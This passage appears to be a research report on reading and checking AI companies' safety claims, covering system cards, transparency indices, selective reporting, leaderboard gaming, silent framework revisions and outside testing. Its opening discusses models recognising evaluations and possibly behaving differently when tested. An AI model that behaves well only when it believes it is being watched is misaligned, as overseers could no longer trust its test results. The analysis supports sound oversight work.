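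If suspicion caused all of DeepSeek's 15-point gap and the model was suspicious in a fifth of episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be 36 percent, compared with 39 percent without suspicion. That error would matter, but it would not make a dangerous model look safe. The error would be much larger if the model recognised nearly every test, or if it behaved well only when it recognised one.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the most blatantly dangerous tasks are both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* concludes that awareness of being tested does not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

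*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates questions that a company's statement about test awareness can easily conflate. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without changing its behaviour. It may also be reacting to the question's format rather than to being tested. The paper argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark, or standard test, can mislead unless the company specifies which kind of awareness it measured.

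Some of this is now fairly easy to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software that estimates how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. The software includes evaluations from current system cards. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. If a company published such an estimate beside each safety score, readers could give less weight to good behaviour on a test that the model nearly always recognises.

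### Do companies explain why their results mean safety?

Even a well-designed test needs an argument that connects the score to the conclusion. In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not provide one, especially for biological weapons and hacking.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. AI Lab Watch objects that the scores seem to suggest the opposite and that OpenAI did not explain how it reached its conclusion from them.

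Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant or which tests it based this conclusion on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman points out, that does not make Sonnet 4 safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous. For one set of three simulated networks used in hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already broken into two of them.

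Google DeepMind's model scored low enough on hacking that Stein-Perlman found the company's conclusion plausible. But Google did not specify what score would have changed its conclusion, so a reader could not tell how close the model had come to that score.

The companies can reasonably reply that some tests are useful only for ruling out danger. Anthropic explained that a model that fails certain hacking challenges is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or help an expert much, because real attacks are harder. For the same reason, a model that passes might still be harmless. By this logic, OpenAI did not have to conclude that o3 was dangerous just because it knew as much virology as an expert. But once a model passes such a test, the test cannot show that the model is safe either, so the company needs other evidence.

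Anthropic had accepted this point for one biology test. It described the test as saturated for Sonnet 3.7, meaning that the model scored too well for the test to rule anything out. In the report on Claude 4, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic wrote that its models were below the threshold on the same test and did not mention its earlier view. Stein-Perlman accepts that some of the companies' unexplained choices may be justified, or at least better than the published summaries suggest, but complains that readers cannot tell which ones.

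Company arguments have changed since then. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Meta made a similar case for Muse Spark in 2026. A company that accepts its model may be dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, rather than explain away high scores. Only three of the 13 companies in the transparency survey had published that kind of evidence.

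In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic draws conclusions about Fable 5 from Mythos 5 because the two share an underlying model. Readers can examine that argument, which is more than Stein-Perlman found in many of the 2025 reports. But Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 was safe enough, and the comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 has the same weakness.

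That is only one claim, and it concerns behaviour rather than weapons. But METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found a similar weakness, even though the report's purpose is to set out the argument. So Stein-Perlman's criticism still held in 2026 for at least some important claims.

### Does transparency work?

Companies also present disclosure as a safety practice, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Publishing a document usually reduces harm only if someone, such as a customer, journalist or regulator, reads it, understands it and makes a safer decision as a result. A company may sometimes behave better because it knows it will have to publish, but that effect also needs to be demonstrated.

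The best-known measure of AI companies' openness covers only what they publish. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover whether a company discloses information such as the energy it used in training, its risk evaluations and its policy on whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time, so the index seems to measure disclosure fairly consistently.

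The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose and was not designed to show whether the disclosures do any good. One indicator asks whether the company evaluates its safeguards and discloses their impact. As worded, a company would earn the point by publishing a sound evaluation showing that its safeguards barely worked, while a company with excellent safeguards would get nothing if it kept the results private. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that IBM is open, but it does not show that its models are safer than other companies' or that its customers make better decisions.

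Changes in the score are difficult to interpret even as a measure of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also changed the indicators, made several stricter and added four companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page. Seven of the nine companies in both editions received lower scores, though they were also scored on the new indicators.

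Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into participating. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored about twice as high on average as those whose information the researchers had to collect, though this may be partly because secretive companies are less willing to participate. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent in a year, which is a more direct sign of declining cooperation.

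The index has at least led companies to publish more. In 2024, every company that had also taken part in 2023 released new information, and in 2025 some disclosed for the first time how they protect their models from theft. Less is public about what happens once people use the models. Companies earned an average of only 29 percent of the points available for disclosing who uses their models and for what. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) likewise found uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting their models' effects, while companies increasingly share information in private.

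Experiments have tested a few of the later steps. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that 44 percent of models on Hugging Face had model cards and that these models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. Popular models may have more conscientious developers, so this does not show that cards attract users. To test whether they do, the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models they left alone.

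The results differed between the two batches. Downloads in the batch of 16 models rose by 29 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 48 percent, while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads in the batch of 26 rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the smaller batch went up also included Thanksgiving, and the comparison group was meant to account for such events.

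Downloads are also a doubtful measure of success. A good account of a model's limitations should discourage people from using the model if it doesn't suit their needs, so a useful safety disclosure might well reduce downloads.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring whether people made better decisions. They asked 330 people to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and paid them for correct answers. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label that exposed two-thirds of the bad systems but made the remaining third look good.

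This partial information helped participants avoid bad systems more often. When six of the ten systems were bad, someone choosing at random would pick a bad one 60 percent of the time, while choosing among the well-labelled systems would reduce that to a third. Participants with labels got about one more answer right in every ten rounds when three or six of the systems were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

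The labels did not significantly change how often people relied on AI. Another 30 participants received full information in a market where nine of the ten systems were bad, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7 percent of their decisions, which cost them money on average. They understood enough to choose the right system, but some relied on it less often than they should have.

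These conditions favoured disclosure because the labels were short and truthful, they appeared beside the choice, and participants learned after each round whether they had been right. A hospital manager reading a 124-page system card has none of these advantages. Presentation may make some difference. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards gave users better support in understanding how a model behaves. Neither Liang's experiment nor Erlei's tested a leading developer's safety report or measured whether disclosure prevented harm from a real AI system.

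Other industries have more experience with the effects of publishing ratings. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers towards the better ones. Public report cards in healthcare also changed providers' behaviour, but some providers began selecting patients according to risk, which can improve a score without improving care. An AI developer could similarly drop a test on which it expected its next model to do badly.

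## Finding what a company left out or changed without saying so

Selective reporting means choosing which results, measures or changes to publish based on how favourable they are. Every number in a selective system card can still be correct, so to find what is missing or changed, the reader has to compare the document with something else, such as the previous system card, a competitor's card, the product on sale or an earlier version of the same policy.

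| The company's choice | How it can flatter the company | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to report | It leaves out a test that went badly | A test in the last system card, or in competitors' cards, that is missing from this one |
| Which version of the model to report | It tests many versions and reports the best score | A version name in the results that customers cannot select |
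| Which measure and comparator to show | It counts differently from last time, or picks a weak rival | A changed denominator, a merged category, an out-of-date rival model |
| Which studies to publish | It releases the reassuring ones | Announced research that never appears, or a long record of successes with no failures |
| Which changes to announce | It describes what it added and passes over what it loosened | Differences between the old and new texts that the company's summary omits |

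All of these signs can have innocent explanations. They justify putting a question to the company, and a good answer may settle the matter.

### Missing tests

The simplest check is to put a company's two latest system cards side by side and record each test's name, number of questions, scoring method and result, along with what the result was compared with. Any test that appears only in the older card needs an explanation. Simula noticed, for example, that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination.

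Comparing a company's documents with a competitor's can also reveal omissions. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan noted that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's post for Claude 3. The selection also differed from the one in OpenAI's own post for GPT-4. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Anthropic's model on the other four benchmarks, but readers couldn't tell from the post.

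Companies have good reasons to drop tests, such as replacing a saturated test with a harder one. But a company can explain the change in one sentence, and ideally it would run both tests once so readers can connect the old results with the new.

Omissions are easier to see in documents that leave out safety almost entirely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but only 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields. Many of the safety sections contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of how anyone had tested it. A card's coverage depended mostly on who made the model and had no meaningful relationship with the model's popularity.

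If a company has never mentioned a test, readers can't notice that its results are missing. Reuel and colleagues address this problem with direct questions in their reporting template. They ask whether the company ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the reported results come from the released model or a different version, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

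They also ask whether the company used a cryptographic commitment, which can make the answers checkable. Before testing begins, the company lists every test it plans to run and publishes a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents. Changing the file would change the code. After the release, the company shows the plan to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that each planned test has a result. The plan can stay secret until then, so this works even for tests about weapons. Public registers serve a similar purpose for drug trials. An auditor cannot use the hash to detect tests that the company ran but left out of the plan.

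### The best of 27 variants

Companies usually train several variants of a model before choosing one to release. A well-documented case of this selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. The score measures what people like rather than what is safe, but the same statistics apply to a safety test.

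Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled votes on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they tested privately.

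Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each has the same true score, μ, but its measured score also contains some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the measured scores average out at μ. The highest of n scores does not. Its expected value is

μ + c × σ

where c depends only on n. For 27 variants c is almost exactly 2, so a company that reports only its best result should expect a score two standard deviations too high, even if every variant is identical.

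Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 percent margins, σ is about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Value of c | Expected excess of the best score, if σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
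| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, so an excess of 22 points could lift a model several places. Most of the excess comes from the first 27 variants, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about three points.

Real variants differ in quality, so the top score reflects both quality and luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so users probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. A company that released it would be giving users a model they liked, but the published score would still be somewhat too high.

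Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper, most strongly the claim that testing ten variants could raise a score by about 100 points. That number came from a simulation, and Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily rather than taking it from the site. This is a good objection. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which is inconsistent with the larger figure.

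Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. If that gain is all luck, σ is about 5 points rather than 11, which is plausible because more votes mean less noise. With those two values of σ, luck would add roughly 10 to 22 points to the best of 27 equally good variants, which is far less than 100 but enough to matter where models' scores are close.

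The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could test so many. Arena answered that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies submit more because they build more. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, as the paper acknowledges. In an earlier statement, reported by The Decoder, Arena's operators had defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant people prefer.

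Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy in force on 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives a model that its maker tested anonymously only a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. This corrects for lucky scores in testing, because the new votes played no part in choosing which variant to release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. The policy does neither, so readers still cannot see how many variants a company tried.

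Llama 4's high score on the Arena leaderboard also came from a model that Meta did not release, a problem that more votes would not have fixed. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators, who explained that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that the public could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", and The Decoder reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The clue available to outsiders was the word "Experimental" in the model's name. A company that wants an early listing must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

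The same thing can happen with a safety test. Suppose a company tests 27 equally safe variants on 200 dangerous requests, and each variant would give harmful answers to 5 percent of such requests in the long run. The luckiest variant would probably fail on only about 2 percent. If the company publishes that variant's score, customers will see more than twice as many failures as they expect. The company can remove this bias by testing the chosen variant again on new requests and publishing that score instead. It therefore helps to know how many variants the company tested and whether the published score comes from a fresh run.

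### Measures and comparators

A percentage can improve because the company changed what it counts. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 95 percent. The next year's model gives the same results, but the company decides that 30 of the 50 requests it answered were ambiguous and removes them from the test. The new model's score is now 950 of 970, or 97.9 percent. Removing the requests may be reasonable, since some test questions are badly written, but to compare the two years the company would have to rescore the old model on the same 970 requests. Merging categories, as OpenAI did with "hate" and "harassment", can also hide a decline in one category if the other improves.

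Critics' figures also depend on what they choose to count. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models on its site at 8.8 percent, when the official figure was 40.9 percent. The smaller number covered only fully open-source models. The paper separately reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data and code stay private, received 29.7 percent of the site's data. Together the two categories come to about 39 percent, close to Arena's figure, so most of the apparent disagreement was about which models to count as open.

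Comparisons with other models deserve the same suspicion. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo, and Chan found that it beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Anthropic mentioned higher reported scores in a footnote, and Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in practice. OpenAI's post for GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7 percent on a general knowledge test, but the company had let GPT-4o reason step by step and had not done this for the models listed beside it. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

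Chan's most important example is OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 could help someone make a biological weapon. The study divided the work into five stages, from the initial idea to releasing the weapon. Students did better with GPT-4 at three stages and experts at all five, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect.

The explanation is a statistical correction. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. With five separate tests, at least one is fairly likely to pass by luck, so a common correction lowers the threshold for each to 1 percent. Chan objects that the five stages are parts of one task, so anyone who wants to know whether GPT-4 helps with the whole task should add up the gains and run a single test. Chan says that the help to experts was significant on that test. Five results that each had a 4 percent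 probability of arising by chance would all miss the 1 percent threshold, even though together they could be strong evidence.

OpenAI's correction is standard and would be right for a study of five unrelated questions. In most research it is the cautious choice, because it guards against reporting an effect that does not exist. In a safety study it is the less cautious choice, because it makes a real danger easier to miss, which is the worse mistake. Readers should check which error a company's method guards against. If the company fixed its main measure before seeing the data, it could not have chosen the method to get a particular result.

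### Research that stays inside the company

A company can also run a study and not publish it. Suppose a product does harm and each study has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the company runs four studies, the chance that at least one misses the harm is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59 percent. The company could then publish only a study that missed it, without any errors in what it published.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that internal review makes selective publication easier, because favourable work can reach a journal more easily than unfavourable work. The paper compares the result to the tobacco industry's research, which reached much more favourable conclusions than independent studies did. Outsiders can rarely prove selection without the internal records, but they can notice a one-sided list of publications, since a company that tries many safety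 measures should have some failures to report. The paper reports no known published research by Facebook on interventions that had failed or done harm.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR.

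The second dispute followed a 2026 New York Times article by Jasmine Sun, which Kyle Saunders describes in *AI Politics 13*. Anonymous sources told Sun that the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane had killed or sidelined several research projects. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, how ChatGPT use differs between men and women and between urban and rural areas, how ChatGPT influences people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane responded on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders points out that Lehane was not denying that OpenAI gave some research a lower priority. According to the sources, OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

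It matters how far each study had got. A company that never starts a study has made a decision about priorities, and Saunders accepts that long-run forecasts about such a new technology may be premature. Stopping a study because of its early results would be much more serious. The sources' account does not establish that OpenAI did this, and nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found. Even so, the rule the sources describe would bias the public record, because favorable findings need no solution and could be published at once.

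Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published research on users who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them. Anthropic also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its programming tool understood their work less well afterwards. Saunders adds that publishing bad results is partly how Anthropic builds its brand.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal what a company did not disclose. New York University professor Damon McCoy, an expert witness in New Mexico's case against Meta, cited the company's internal tests. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the tests showed Meta's chatbots violating its content policies up to 67 percent of the time. Meta said it had halted the product's release after the testing. If so, the figure does not measure failures among real users, because testing kept the product off the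 market. Internal documents disclosed in court need to be described as carefully as a company's own claims, starting with the version and the date.

Outsiders can look for omissions by listing what a company must know from running its service, such as how often users mention suicide or how many banned users return, and comparing the list with what the company has published. A public research plan also helps, because readers can later ask for the results.

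### Changes to a model already on sale

Even complete and honest test results become misleading if the company changes the product afterwards. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published what an outsider would need to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one that was tested.

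Version names are of limited help in spotting changes. All nine companies offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. It disclosed such an upgrade in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the name would not have noticed the change.

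The company may also change how its product behaves without changing the model, by editing a filter, the hidden instructions it adds to every conversation, or the rules that decide which model answers. Abraham and Bucknall count such a change as a silent update if it is undisclosed and materially affects what users see. Their scores come from one person's reading of public documents, although a co-author checked the evidence for each score. The companies may keep excellent private records of which model they tested. A buyer can ask for the dated version that the safety results describe, and for notice before the company changes the model or its safeguards.

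### Silent revisions of safety frameworks

Changes to a written policy are easier to study, because anyone who has kept the old text can compare it with the new one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined the safety frameworks of all 12 developers that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a company pledges to follow a practice, in wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

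For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu also recorded new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material, rather than mere rewording, if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

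Zhu then read what the company itself had published about the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change was announced if a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

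strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Companies published some account of what they changed for eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The lenient rate counts only the unmentioned changes and is 30 percent (118/392). The strict rate also counts the partly announced ones and is 64 percent (252/392). Zhu left the other four revisions out of both rates because they were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

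| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

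The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company announces a change to a whole section in one vague sentence, and Zhu counts six commitments in that section, the result can be six partly announced changes. Counting by section instead lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

Some of the changes are substantial. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The second version replaced this with a clause that leaves third-party testing to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the change. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", which removed the number a reader could have checked. In the announcement, the company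 described the definitions as "sharpened". Meta was more direct about one of its retreats, stating in its changelog that the consequence of reaching the high-risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, or 75 percent. Zhu counted a change that went in both directions as a weakening, and leaving those out reduces the share to 70 percent. The calculation also excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, these 230 changes would make up about 48 percent of the total. The 75 percent figure therefore does not show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker. It also does not show whether a given weakening was a mistake, since a company may drop a commitment that did no good.

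Weakenings were harder to find in the companies' accounts than strengthenings were. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, though in some only barely. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. Companies were therefore about equally likely to omit a weakening and a strengthening altogether, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

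This result depends on the hardest judgement in the study, whether a change was announced or only partly announced. A Claude model helped with the first pass through the documents, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the coding. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and knew the hypothesis, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two newer Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went. On whether the company had announced a change, their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

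After rechecking, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The safest reading is that, in their own accounts, companies leave out or blur well over half of the material changes to individual commitments. The share they leave out entirely is less certain. There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether AI companies do worse than banks or airlines when they revise their policies.

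Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may record the changes they set out to make and miss the smaller ones that came with them. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why companies describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu thinks the pattern fits an organisation that likes to display its new measures, though it could also arise if the writers were simply enthusiastic about what they had added.

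### What companies must publish when they revise a framework

California and the EU already regulate these revisions. According to Zhu's summary of the rules, a large developer covered by California's SB 53 has 30 days after materially modifying its framework to publish the new version with a justification. Signatories of the EU Code must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, but the public may see only a summary or nothing at all.

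A company can give a reason for a revision without making clear what it changed. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve, and now promises one at least every 12 months. Its changelog explains this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the discussions may now be half as frequent.

The California law has had no visible effect on this so far. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent for the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few for the increase to mean much.

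Longer explanations do not seem to solve the problem either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. The company explained at length why it was loosening promises to act alone, but never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, though eight revisions are too few to measure the relationship well.

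A marked-up copy, or redline, works better because it shows every deletion and insertion, whether or not the company thinks it important. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but the two written summaries published with it did not identify two of them on the strict reading.

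Redlines mark a corrected comma as prominently as a deleted promise, and they do not show whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. In a heavily rewritten document, nearly every line may be marked. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu would accept a redline as meeting that duty, but readers would be better served by having both, because they could start with the list and use the redline to find anything it missed.

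Readers who have both versions of a document can make their own redline with a word processor. Old versions can be hard to get, so readers may want to save a dated copy of any framework they rely on. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version label. In one, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available. The Internet Archive preserves some earlier copies, and a nonprofit called The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against the texts.

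## Testing a claim from outside the company

Reading a company's documents can show that it still makes a promise, but someone has to use the product to find out whether the company keeps it. Anyone with an ordinary account can run a useful test. They have an advantage over testers the company invites, because the company can't choose their questions, give them a special version of the model or easily tell them apart from other users.

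### Running a test with an ordinary account

Suppose a company announces on 1 March that its chatbot no longer gives weight-loss advice to people who say they have an eating disorder. (The company and its figures are invented.)

The tester should start by saving a dated copy of the announcement and restating the claim precisely. Restating it usually turns up unanswered questions, such as whether the claim covers the phone app as well as the website, or whether it applies when someone mentioned the disorder twenty messages earlier. If the company doesn't specify, the tester can test each case and report the results separately. It is also fair to wait until the company says the change has reached all users.

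The tester then writes the test cases and the scoring rule before sending any messages. Someone who improvises questions tends to pursue whatever produced the first bad answer, and may end up with many versions of one failure. For this claim, the tester might write 200 messages and count an answer as a failure if it contains a calorie target or a fasting schedule. The tester should also write 100 harmless messages, such as requests for a soup recipe from people who mention no disorder, to catch excessive refusals. Publishing a hash of the plan lets the tester prove later that the rule didn't change.

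The messages should resemble what people actually write, including the spelling mistakes and long preambles. Posts on public forums are a better source than the tester's imagination. The tester should keep the default settings and start a fresh conversation for each message, since earlier messages affect the answer. Chatbots can also answer the same message differently each time, so it helps to send each one several times. The repeats show how consistent the chatbot is, but sending 200 messages five times each still tests only 200 cases.

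The tester records the date, country, account type and version name for every answer, along with any notice that a different model replied. The result applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test.

At least two people should then score the answers without knowing which product they came from. If the test compares the chatbot before and after the announcement, the tester should mix the two sets of answers and remove the dates, because a rater who expects the new version to fail will tend to find failures in ambiguous answers. The tester should publish how often the raters agreed and the rule for settling disagreements.

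Before publishing, the tester sends the company the failed conversations and gives it time to investigate. The company may find a mistake, such as an account still on the old version. If an answer could help someone do serious harm, the tester should share the details only with the company or a suitable public body, and publish the count.

If the company announces a fix, the tester reruns the old cases along with a new set of the same kind. Suppose the chatbot originally failed 30 of 200 cases. After the fix, it fails only 2 of the same 200 but 24 of 200 new ones. The company has mostly repaired the examples it received, and 24 failures is too close to the original 30 to show any wider improvement.

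### What the count can and can't show

Thirty failures in 200 cases is a failure rate of 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance variation among cases of this kind, so the rate for real users could fall outside it if they ask different questions.

The test may still refute the claim. If the company said its chatbot "never" gives such advice, one well-documented failure contradicts it. If the company said the chatbot fails 1 percent of the time, the tester should expect about two failures in 200 cases and would see six or more by chance less than 2 percent of the time. This argument works only if the test cases come from the population the claim covers.

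Estimating the failure rate across all use is much harder, because it depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose a safeguard catches 99 percent of blunt requests and 60 percent of indirect ones. If 90 percent of the company's test requests are blunt, it will report a success rate of about 95 percent. If 30 percent of an outsider's test requests are blunt, the outsider will report about 72 percent for the same safeguard. Both results are correct for the requests tested, but the success rate in actual use could be higher or lower than both.

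Outside testers can make their results more useful by reporting each kind of request separately. The company can then weight those results by how often its users make each kind of request. If the company replies that the outside test was unrepresentative, it may well be right, but it also has the logs needed to publish a better estimate.

### An announced fix to Grok

On 14 January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X announced restrictions to stop Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, from undressing people in images. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the announcement followed a global backlash over images of women and children.

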